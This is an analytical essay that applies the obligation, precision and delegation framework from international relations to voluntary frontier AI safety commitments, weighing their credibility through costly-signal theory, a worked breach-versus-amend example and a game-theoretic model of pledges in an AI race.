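# How Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments Are Designed: Obligation, Precision and Delegation

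## The commitments and the three dimensions used to compare them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish some of what they learn and, in the extreme case, withhold a model whose risks they cannot control. These are voluntary commitments: public promises about future conduct that their authors do not intend to be legally binding. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time.

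Voluntary commitments vary widely. One may name a test, a date and an outside examiner, while another expresses little more than goodwill. Neither has legal force, but an outsider can detect a breach far more easily when the text names a test and a date. The labels "binding" and "non-binding" are too coarse to compare such texts. International relations scholars developed a finer vocabulary for agreements between states about 25 years ago.

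### Four sets of promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), share safety findings with one another and publish more about what their models can and cannot do.

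In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of what is now called a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic's policy was a promise to the public that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai and most of the American developers. Each agreed to publish its own safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable.

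On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The six were Elon Musk and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that they committed their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and a supervising board committee. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight, though Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding".

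### Obligation, precision and delegation

The three dimensions come from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), part of a special issue of *International Organization* on why states write some agreements as strict law and others as loose declarations. The paper treats legalization as the combined degree of obligation, precision and delegation. Its model case is an act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant. The act binds everyone in the country (obligation) and leaves no doubt about what it requires (precision), and courts and agencies have the power to interpret and enforce it (delegation). Few international agreements come close to this on all three dimensions, and an agreement can be strong on one while weak on the others.

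Obligation here means legal obligation. A state under such an obligation may not drop it when its preferences change. If it breaks the rule, it incurs responsibility and owes reparation. Once a commitment is law, the parties can no longer argue purely in terms of interest or power. They have to argue about the text, its purpose, its history and its exceptions.

The ladder of obligation has six rungs:

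- At the top are unconditional duties in language that shows an intention to be bound. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for instance, makes a mission's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be".
- Next come "political treaties", formally binding, which everybody expects states to abandon if circumstances change.
- Then come duties with reservations, conditions or escape clauses. The climate convention of the 1990s asks parties to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities.
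- Hortatory duties follow, such as the requirement that members of the International Monetary Fund "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.
- Below these are recommendations and guidelines, together with norms from bodies that have no power to make law, such as the UN General Assembly.
- At the bottom are texts that expressly deny any intention to create legal duties. The 1992 principles on the management of forests have the words "Non-Legally Binding" in their title.

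A state that feels wronged under the forest principles can complain, appeal to shared norms and apply political pressure, but it cannot bring a legal claim or seek a legal remedy. Abbott and colleagues thought more research was needed on whether this difference matters in practice, at least where no strong third party backs the rule. But they noted that states take great care over how they frame their agreements, which suggests that states believe it matters.

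Precision is how far a rule narrows the range of reasonable interpretations. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" defines a violation in advance, while "Do not drive recklessly" leaves somebody to decide afterwards, on the facts of the case. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. The most precise provisions on the scale are determinate rules, which raise only narrow questions of interpretation. Next come rules that raise substantial but limited questions, then provisions that leave broad discretion, then standards that have meaning only in a specific situation. At the lowest level, nobody can determine whether conduct complies at all. The labour agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement, with its duty to "provide for high labor standards", belongs somewhere in the lower half of the scale.

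National legal systems can use vague standards because courts and agencies fill them in over time. Few international bodies have that power, so the states governed by an imprecise norm usually interpret it themselves. Precision therefore matters more in agreements among states than in domestic law, and it will matter even more for companies.

Delegation is the grant of authority to third parties to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. It is ranked on two scales. The scale for disputes runs from pure political bargaining through institutionalised bargaining, mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration to courts, the strongest of which are open to private complainants and can supplement the rules. The scale for making and carrying out rules runs from a forum for negotiation through normative statements, recommendations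 with confidential monitoring, and monitoring with publicity to, much higher up, binding regulations with central enforcement. Abbott and colleagues do not use coercion as the test, because monitoring can act as an implicit sanction on a state that wants others to trust it, and much international law matters without any central enforcer.

Greater precision can mean less delegation. A vague rule gives discretion to whoever interprets it, whether that is the rule's author or a court. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for tight definitions of every crime because it wanted to keep the court's authority narrow. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, note that precision is evidence of high legalization but may also be evidence of low delegation. This is a reason for caution about adding the three dimensions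 into a single score.

### Eight combinations

If each dimension is rated only high or low, there are eight combinations. Abbott and colleagues list them roughly from most to least legalized.

| Row | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | European Community law; the world trade agreement on intellectual property |
| II | High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
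| III | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol; US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21 |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank; UN specialised agencies |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven; spheres of influence |

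The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, belongs in row III. The parties bound themselves fully to elaborate and exact rules but gave no outside body significant authority to apply them.

Agenda 21, the programme on environment and development that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is about as detailed as a treaty and covers many subjects. The governments clearly intended it to be non-binding and left its implementation to relatively weak UN agencies. The table lists its delegation as "high" but adds "moderate" in brackets because the agencies received administrative power, not judicial power, which a text that creates no legal duty almost never grants.

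The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 came out of a conference on security and cooperation in Europe. Its parties specified that it could not go on the UN's register of treaties, to signal that international law did not govern it. They also delegated little authority. But the Act contained fairly definite undertakings, so Abbott and colleagues place it in row VII of their table. They mark its precision as "high" there but call it "moderately precise" in their prose, because the table's coding is coarse and allows only two values.

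The order of the rows gives obligation the most weight, delegation less and precision the least, but it is rough. Abbott and colleagues say that the binding but mostly hortatory Vienna ozone convention might be more legalized than Agenda 21, which stands above it, and that Helsinki could reasonably rank above row VI. They also regard row II as virtually equal to row I in many cases, because a court applying a vague rule eventually produces a precise body of law. Their example is American antitrust law, which grew out of a few broad phrases in the Sherman Act.

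The distinction between hard and soft law comes from the same table. Hard law is high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law is weak on at least one of them but still guides conduct. Lawyers use the terms somewhat differently. A treaty that every lawyer considers binding can still be soft law in this sense if its terms are vague or nobody has the authority to rule on them. The boundary is also not sharp. Abbott and colleagues describe row III as still "quite hard", even though its delegation is weak.

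A regime can also move from row to row. Governments began work on the ozone layer in 1985 with the Vienna convention, which imposed few specific obligations, and added the exact rules of the Montreal Protocol two years later. They then developed a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, at first an aspirational text, led to a covenant that imposes legal duties. Abbott and colleagues decline to generalise from such cases, noting that other regimes, such as the one for whaling, have stayed roughly where they were, and that the rules on exchange rates became looser. A soft promise about AI will therefore not necessarily lead to a law.

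### Strictness and effects

Two things are missing from the scheme, both by design, and readers tend to smuggle them back in.

Obligation, precision and delegation do not measure how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues point out that a declaration that expressly disclaims legal force could have the same content as a treaty or a statute. An AI company might promise, in exact words and with an outside auditor, to go on doing what it already does. That commitment would rank high on precision and delegation but require no change in the company's behavior. Another company might promise in one vague sentence never to build a dangerous model, which would demand a great deal.

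Abbott and colleagues also leave compliance out of their definition, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance. A vague rule can constrain behavior more than a precise one. In an example they borrow from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 will not slow them down, but a sign reading "drive slowly" will if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed.

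High compliance may only show that a rule was easy to follow. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom make this argument in a well-known article included in *International Law and International Relations*, edited by Simmons and Steinberg (2007). They accept that states generally keep their treaties, but argue that this is because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A perfect compliance record is therefore weak evidence until one knows what was promised.

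More legalization is not necessarily better. In their *Introduction* to the special issue, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues reject the idea that legalization is a superior form of institution and treat the softer variants as equally worth studying.

### From states to companies

The scheme needs some changes before it can describe promises by companies, especially in how it measures obligation. Abbott and colleagues hold that legal obligation differs in kind from duties that rest on morality alone, so Trump's phrase "morally binding" does not raise the 2026 accord's score. The Seoul text describes its contents as "voluntary commitments", and a safety framework is a policy that a company adopts for itself. All four sets of promises therefore score at the low end for obligation and can fall only in rows IV, VI, VII and VIII of the eight-row table. Because their scores are nearly the same, this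 measure cannot distinguish between them.

Another difference is that significant agreements between states are presumed to be legally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, while a policy on a company's website carries no comparable presumption. States that want a non-binding agreement therefore have to say so.

One solution is to divide the bottom of the obligation scale using the distinctions from its middle. Those levels separate unconditional duties, conditional duties, exhortations and recommendations. They differ mostly in wording, so a text without legal force can show the same differences as a treaty. A company can write that it will not release a certain kind of model, that it will not do so unless a rival does, that it aims not to, or that developers in general should not. None of these sentences creates a legal duty. Still, a company that releases the model after writing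 "will not" has plainly broken its word, while one that wrote "aims not to" can reply that it tried. On this finer scale, obligation means how strongly the promise is worded, and its legal effect is a separate question. That question remains open because companies, unlike states, operate under national consumer protection and securities laws, which can attach consequences to a statement whatever its author intended.

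Treaties also differ from these commitments in having parties who can respond to a breach. If one state breaks a treaty, the injured state has standing to complain and may withhold something in return. Much of a treaty's force, even without a court, comes from the prospect of such retaliation. A safety framework has no counterparty. The White House and Seoul promises were made to governments, but a non-binding promise gives the government that receives it no legal claim.

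Of the three dimensions, precision needs the least change to apply to these commitments. There are even fewer outside checks here than in the setting Abbott and colleagues had in mind, since the company that writes a framework normally also interprets it and can amend it. Vague wording therefore leaves the company almost free to decide what the commitment requires. Ee and O'Brien point to an example in the 2023 commitments, under which companies would release model weights "only when intended". The commitments include no guidance on how companies should decide this, so on its face the wording allows any deliberate release.

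Delegation also carries over, provided it still means delegation to third parties. A company's safety officer is part of the company, so giving the officer the power to interpret the framework only divides work within the company that wrote it. This is true even though the officer may do more to keep the company to its promise than a timid outsider would. The same applies to the internal team in the 2026 accord and to the board committee, even if the committee's members are independent of management. The accord's external auditor does count as a third party, as would a government agency or an independent testing organisation.

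Bradley and Kelley use the term "international delegation" only when at least two states give an international body the authority to decide or act. This definition excludes companies, but their way of measuring the extent of a delegation can also be applied to a company's delegation to an auditor. They consider the legal effect of the body's decisions and how independent the body is. They also distinguish eight kinds of authority, including adjudication, monitoring and enforcement, and advice. An auditor that the company chooses, pays and may ignore has only limited advisory authority.

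### The objection that the scheme is too narrow

A year later, in *Alternatives to “Legalization”* (2001), the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the law professor Stephen Toope criticized the scheme even as applied to states. They argued that law is a broad social phenomenon found in the practices, beliefs and traditions of societies, and that treaties and tribunals are only its most visible part. They suggested that "legal bureaucratization" would be a more accurate name for what the three dimensions measure.

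Finnemore and Toope pointed out that customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as right, barely figures in the scheme, although it shapes the rules on the use of force. States settle maritime boundaries under an imprecise norm of "equity" and largely respect the results. Outside Europe, human rights law has influenced governments without any compulsory court. Finnemore and Toope also used the special issue's own evidence against it. Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink had compared three areas of human rights in Latin America and found the least compliance on torture, the most legalized area, and the most on democratic governance, the least legalized. The definition makes no claim about compliance, so this finding does not refute it, but it does raise the question of what the definition is for, which Finnemore and Toope pressed.

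Finnemore and Toope's most fundamental objection is that the scheme's account of obligation is circular. It identifies legal obligation by the legal procedures and arguments that the obligation brings into play, which does not explain why anyone feels bound. They attribute that feeling to legitimacy. In their view, people feel bound by rules that are general, clear, public, consistent with one another, reasonably constant over time, possible to follow and in line with what officials actually do. People feel more bound when they helped make the rules and understand why they are necessary.

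*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001) argues that the critics offer no alternative that gains the breadth they want without losing coherence. It also rejects the charge that the original argument was static, and asks for a research programme that would test the critics' many empirical claims fairly.

This seems right to me as a defence of a working tool. Two readers who rate a document on the three dimensions will mostly agree. It is much harder to see how they could judge from the text whether anyone feels obliged. But the lack of an alternative does not remove the circularity, and leaving out felt obligation is a more serious problem for companies than for states. A treaty is legally binding whether or not anybody feels obliged by it. When a company's promise has no legal force, a sense of obligation may be a large part of why the company keeps it, along with reputation and the fear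 of regulation.

Some of Finnemore and Toope's tests of legitimacy can be applied to the text of a company's framework and its history. Anyone can check whether the framework is public, whether it is possible to follow, and whether the company has kept it reasonably constant or rewritten it when it became inconvenient. Participation is harder to assess. The companies wrote their own frameworks, so the theory implies that they should feel unusually bound by them. But the theory was built for states making law with other states, and it does not address whether this holds when the people who drafted the rules also have the most to gain from lenient ones.

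## Why parties choose soft terms, and when a soft promise can be believed

States often choose soft agreements when they could have had treaties, and their reasons help show how far anyone should rely on those agreements. A government that keeps its terms loose because nobody yet understands the problem may well intend to keep its word, but a government that does so to be able to abandon the agreement later probably does not.

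### What soft terms offer

The standard account is *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars behind the three-dimensional scheme. They start with the advantages of hard law, above all that it makes promises more credible, then argue that parties often have good reasons to give up some of that credibility. Soft terms are easier to negotiate and take away less of a state's control over its own affairs. They also leave room to learn when nobody knows how an arrangement will turn out, and they allow compromise between parties with different interests and unequal power.

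Hard agreements are slow to negotiate because breaking them has serious consequences. Governments bring in lawyers, argue over each clause and often need a legislature's consent. This helps explain why the Seoul commitments, a short text that companies from several legal systems accepted, are soft. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in a September 2026 essay, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. But a company that writes its own safety framework only has to satisfy its lawyers and settle internal disagreements. No rival or foreign ministry can hold up the text, so the difficulty of negotiating explains little about why these frameworks are soft.

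Control is a better explanation, and it fits all four sets of promises. A state that accepts hard law loses some sovereignty, and it loses the most when an outside body gains the power to decide. A company similarly loses some control over when it releases a product, whom it lets into its systems and what it discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), judges that neither has fully delivered, because both have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. The trouble with this reason is that a company making a promise is supposed to give up some control, and the more freedom it keeps, the less it has promised.

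Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give a more charitable reason for avoiding penalties. When one state punishes another, the punished state's loss usually benefits no one. A harsher penalty deters more breaches, but it also increases the loss from each breach that still occurs. On their "loss avoidance" theory, states choose soft terms when the expected losses from sanctions outweigh the value of the violations that the sanctions would deter. Part of this carries over to AI. If a careful company misses a promised test by accident and its customers leave for a careless rival, the penalty makes everyone less safe. The argument is much weaker for a deliberate decision to release a dangerous model, which a heavy penalty might prevent.

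Uncertainty is the reason for soft terms that fits AI best. A company that fixed its tests in 2023 designed them for models that could do far less than today's, and some of those tests are now useless. But uncertainty does not require vague wording. Abbott and Snidal note that a precise agreement can include a provision for renegotiating it as events unfold. A company could likewise promise to run a specific test for one year and set a date to review it. Uncertainty also affects some promises much more than others. In 2023 nobody knew which test would best reveal whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a company needs to know much less to promise that it will publish the results or show them to an outsider.

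Soft terms also help parties with different goals sign the same document. The Seoul text, for example, left each company to set its own thresholds. A loose text can also become more important after it is signed. Abbott and Snidal observe that American negotiators and the American public underestimated how much the Helsinki Final Act would come to matter. Compromise takes at least two parties, so it can explain why a company's own framework is soft only if the compromise was between groups within the company, such as its safety and sales staff.

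### The suspicion of cheap talk

A less generous explanation is that soft promises are cheap talk. In game theory, cheap talk is a message that binds nobody, that the speaker loses nothing by sending and that the listener cannot check. The listener should believe it only if the speaker has nothing to gain from lying. On this view, companies make vague promises to win goodwill from regulators, recruits, customers and investors while giving up almost nothing.

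Anthropic has faced this charge more than most. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack but disagreed with it. After years of listening to corporate spin, he judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. Others have pointed to the timing of the company's statements. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The technology blog TechTrenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, lists several more coincidences but concedes that it cannot prove anyone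 planned them. They are weak evidence, because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any announcement would fall close to one or the other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei openly describes the goodwill that responsible practices earn Anthropic. He writes that many recruits joined because of one such practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Mowshowitz has a small worry that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

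Sincere and insincere companies can both earn goodwill by making promises, so goodwill does not show which kind a company is. But it gives the company something to lose, which makes its promises more credible. For example, a firm that recruits people with a promise may lose them if it breaks that promise.

The wording of the promises is better evidence of why companies choose soft terms. If they choose them because they are still learning, the wording should be loosest where they know least, and it should tighten as they learn. If they want goodwill without giving anything up, the wording should be loosest where keeping the promise would require the most sacrifice, and it should loosen further as the time to keep it approaches.

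A third possibility is that a soft promise prevents a harder rule. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, criticise earlier scholars for treating hard and soft law almost exclusively as alternatives or complements, when they often work against each other. A company that cites its own framework as a reason to reject a bill would be using soft law this way. Amodei's November essay does the reverse, at least on its face, by asking for binding legislation. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". TechTrenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching in Congress, which would have displaced some state rules on AI safety. The draft leaked in October, and an Anthropic policy lead said soon afterwards that the company would revise that part.

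### Four kinds of costly signal

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect will be kept, even when breaking it would benefit whoever made it. According to Guzman (2003), states can make their promises more credible by using a formal treaty, accepting compulsory dispute settlement and setting up monitoring. Each gives a state more to lose by breaking its promise, yet states often leave them out. An AI company's voluntary commitment is by definition not a formal treaty, but the company can still send a costly signal. This is a statement or act that is evidence of the sender's intentions because the sender loses something by making it or by going back on it.

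*Decoding Intentions*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies this idea to AI. It distinguishes four mechanisms by when the sender incurs the costs.

| Signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On going back on a public commitment | Policy statements; public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration; large investments in testing facilities |
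| Instalment costs | Later, over a period | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the cost | More interpretable models; work on industry standards |

Tied hands and sunk costs make a promise believable in different ways. A company that ties its hands stands to lose a lot if it breaks its promise, but loses nothing if it keeps it. A sunk cost is gone whether or not the company keeps its word, but it is evidence that the company cares about safety, because a firm that cared nothing for safety would be unlikely to have spent the money. CSET's general definition, a price that the sender pays for backing down, therefore describes tied hands better than sunk costs.

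Instalments give outsiders new evidence with every payment, and a warning when the payments stop. Reducible costs are harder to interpret. If research into how a model works also makes the model easier to sell, a company might do the research without caring about safety, but the commercial benefit also makes it likely to continue.

One of CSET's three case studies, on companies' release of large language models, treats the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 as a costly signal. The card was a long public account of the model's risks and the work done to reduce them, and it exposed OpenAI to criticism. The case study also counts Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a comparable product, which meant giving up an early lead. CSET warns that companies may weigh such drawbacks differently from governments, and that audiences misread signals when they lack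 the context to judge them.

### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 came with several unilateral steps, and two of them test these ideas well. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research how to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, Amodei said that the company would extend the pretraining delay if its progress by January was not good enough, and that it might lengthen the 14 days over time. He added that the delay was not a response to a security incident.

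The pretraining delay is mainly a sunk cost, since by January Anthropic will have lost the six weeks whatever it does next. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But a sunk cost is a signal only if others can see it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. TechTrenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

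TechTrenches also quotes the best evidence that the delay is real. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, more than a month before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". TechTrenches presents this as a sign of spin, because Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even TechTrenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure makes the delay more believable than the essay alone could, though it does not show that the work would otherwise have begun in November.

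InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. Their time is an expense, but some of it is a reducible cost, because a company whose most valuable property is its model weights has its own reasons to protect them from theft.

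The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company has better methods in January than it had in November.

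The strength of a signal depends on what the sender gives up. Going six weeks without a new product could hurt Anthropic if rivals are close behind, even if the delay postpones danger by only days. But if the effect is that small because research carries on almost as before, Anthropic also loses little of its long-term position. The estimate is therefore some evidence that Anthropic gave up less than "six weeks" suggests.

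Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors saw the delay as a loss or as good publicity. The company had been listed since 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

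The 14-day wait is an instalment cost, since it delays Anthropic again with every frontier model. It also ties the company's hands a little, because Amodei announced it publicly. This constraint is weak because Amodei calls the wait an experiment and exempts research on alignment, security and safety. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did during them.

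If Anthropic keeps this less publicized promise, it matters more than the one that made the headlines. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

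These figures depend on the words "throughout the period". Each new model is likely to be more useful for research than the last, so Anthropic gives up more with each 14-day wait. Anthropic will be most tempted to skip the wait, or to decide that some piece of work counts as safety research, when the wait does the most good.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation makes the problem clearer. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real company.

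Suppose a company would gain 100 units, say millions of dollars, by breaking a promise. If people notice and agree that it was a breach, the company loses customers, staff and political goodwill worth 400. If nobody notices, or people cannot agree that the promise covered the case, it loses nothing.

If there is a 10% chance that people will notice a breach and agree that it is one, the expected loss is 40. Breaking the promise then brings a net gain of 60, so a company that cares only about money will break it. At 30%, the expected loss is 120, and the company does better to keep its promise. The break-even point is 25%.

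The difference between 10% and 30% could come entirely from the wording, without closer monitoring or harsher punishment. Suppose outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing what the company did. If the text is so vague that they would agree on a breach only one time in six, the chance that they notice the conduct and agree it was a breach is 10%. If the text is clear enough for them to agree half the time, that chance is 30%.

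If the company rewrites the promise before it acts, its action no longer breaks the promise. The amendment attracts some criticism, which lowers the company's payoff by 50.

| Chance of a breach that people notice and agree on | Break the promise | Amend it first, then act | Keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +60 | +50 | 0 |
| 30% | −20 | +50 | 0 |

At a 30% chance of detection, the promise that seemed safe earlier fails, because the company can amend it at a cost of 50 and still come out 50 ahead. At 10%, the company breaches it outright, which pays slightly better than amending. Breaching and amending cost the same at 12.5%. Above that, better monitoring no longer protects the promise, because the company will amend it instead. The promise holds only if the gain from abandoning it is smaller than the cost of the cheaper option, which at 30% is amending, at 50, rather than breaching, at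 120.

Each of the three dimensions changes a different part of the sum:

- Obligation mostly changes the 400, because a company has more to lose by breaking a firmly worded promise.
- Precision changes the chance that people who notice the conduct will agree that it was a breach. It can also raise the price of an amendment, since a deleted number is easier to spot than a new reading of the word "appropriate".
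- Delegation changes the chance of notice, if an outsider monitors the company, and the chance of agreement, if an outsider rules on what the text means. If the company needs an outsider's consent to amend the text, delegation also raises the 50.

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan could matter more than the delay because their task includes verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. This makes it more likely that someone will notice if the company breaks any of its promises. It doesn't make those promises harder for the company to amend unless the evaluators also get a say in amendments.

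None of the dimensions changes the gain from breaking a promise, which is 100 in the example and depends on the market and on what rivals are doing. In a July 2026 open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If that pressure raises the gain from 100 to 150, an expected loss of 120 no longer deters a breach, even where amendment is impossible. A company can therefore keep a promise for years and then abandon it when competition tightens, even if neither its character nor the text has changed.

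The 400 is not fixed either. A breach damages a company's reputation only if the audience takes it as a sign of how the company will behave elsewhere, and the company can try to prevent that. Abbott and Snidal give the example of the United States, which frequently violated its treaties with Native American nations in the nineteenth century and worked to present them as different in kind from its agreements with European states. Abbott and Snidal read this effort as evidence that the damage to its reputation would otherwise have spread. An AI company can similarly describe a broken promise as an early draft, or as an aspiration that nobody should have taken for a commitment.

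Setting every number in the example as high as possible is not necessarily best. Making a commitment hard to amend also discourages a company from correcting a test that has turned out to be useless, and the need for such corrections was the best argument for soft terms. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from studies of private contracts that coercive sanctions can crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping their word, and they explore whether the same happens between states. The example omits such reasons. A company whose managers feel bound by their promises will keep some that, by the example's arithmetic, it would do better to break, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many.

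### Pledges in a model of an AI race

The calculation above includes only one company. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who compete and can make pledges to one another. The model supports a narrower conclusion than the title, which might suggest that voluntary promises are enough.

Two developers race towards a large prize, which takes an average of 100 rounds of work to reach. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. A safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one moves faster, at 1.5 in the main examples. The first to finish takes the prize, or they share it if they tie. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

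Whether developers gain from ignoring precautions depends on the risk of disaster. When the prize is large enough to outweigh the other payoffs, two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better as a pair if their chance of avoiding disaster is above 1/1.5, or about 67%. This means that ignoring precautions is best for the developers collectively when the risk is below about 33%. Above that, both would be better off if both were safe. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so competition favours recklessness until the risk reaches about 78%. In general, if unsafe developers are *s* times as fast as safe ones, the lower limit is 1 − 1/*s* and the upper limit is 1 − 1/(3*s*). The developers need outside intervention only between these limits, where each has a reason to do what leaves both worse off.

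Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, without assuming that developers reason their way to a strategy. Each developer tends to copy those that do better and occasionally tries something new. Han and colleagues then calculate which strategies prevail in the long run.

Punishing everyone who ignores precautions helps in the middle zone, but if the punishment is severe and easy to impose, it also suppresses fast development where the risk is low and speed benefits the developers as a group. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology it usually does not.

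Pledges offer a way round this. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement stands only if both accept it. A developer that pledges and then ignores precautions faces a penalty. One that openly refuses to pledge faces none. There are five strategies:

- pledge, and stay safe while the agreement stands, but never punish a cheat;
- stay safe without pledging;
- pledge and cheat;
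- refuse to pledge and ignore precautions;
- pledge, stay safe with a partner that also pledges, and punish a partner that cheats.

In the main examples, the penalty cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. The developer that punishes also slows down, from 1 to 0.7 when punishment is efficient and to 0 when it is not. In a second version, an outside institution imposes the penalty and the other developer loses no speed.

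The results are close to ideal in all three zones. At low risk, most developers openly refuse to pledge and go fast. In the lower part of the middle zone, developers that pledge and punish take over. At higher risk, developers stay safe without needing a pledge. The version with an institution gives similar results, although a weaker penalty achieves less in the middle zone. When punishment is inefficient, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues conclude that developers need an effective way to punish those who break their pledges, and suggest damage to public reputation as one possibility.

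So the pledges in this model are voluntary only when they are signed. After that they are binding, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them through legal contracts. Without the penalty, a party could break its pledge, lose only the small amount it gave up to make it, and still benefit from a partner that had slowed down. The promises that AI companies have made remain voluntary after signing, because the companies can break them without a penalty fixed in advance. In the terms of the worked example, the model assumes that everyone notices a breach after one round and agrees that it was a breach, and it offers no way to amend a pledge. It shows what pledges can do once all those problems have been solved.

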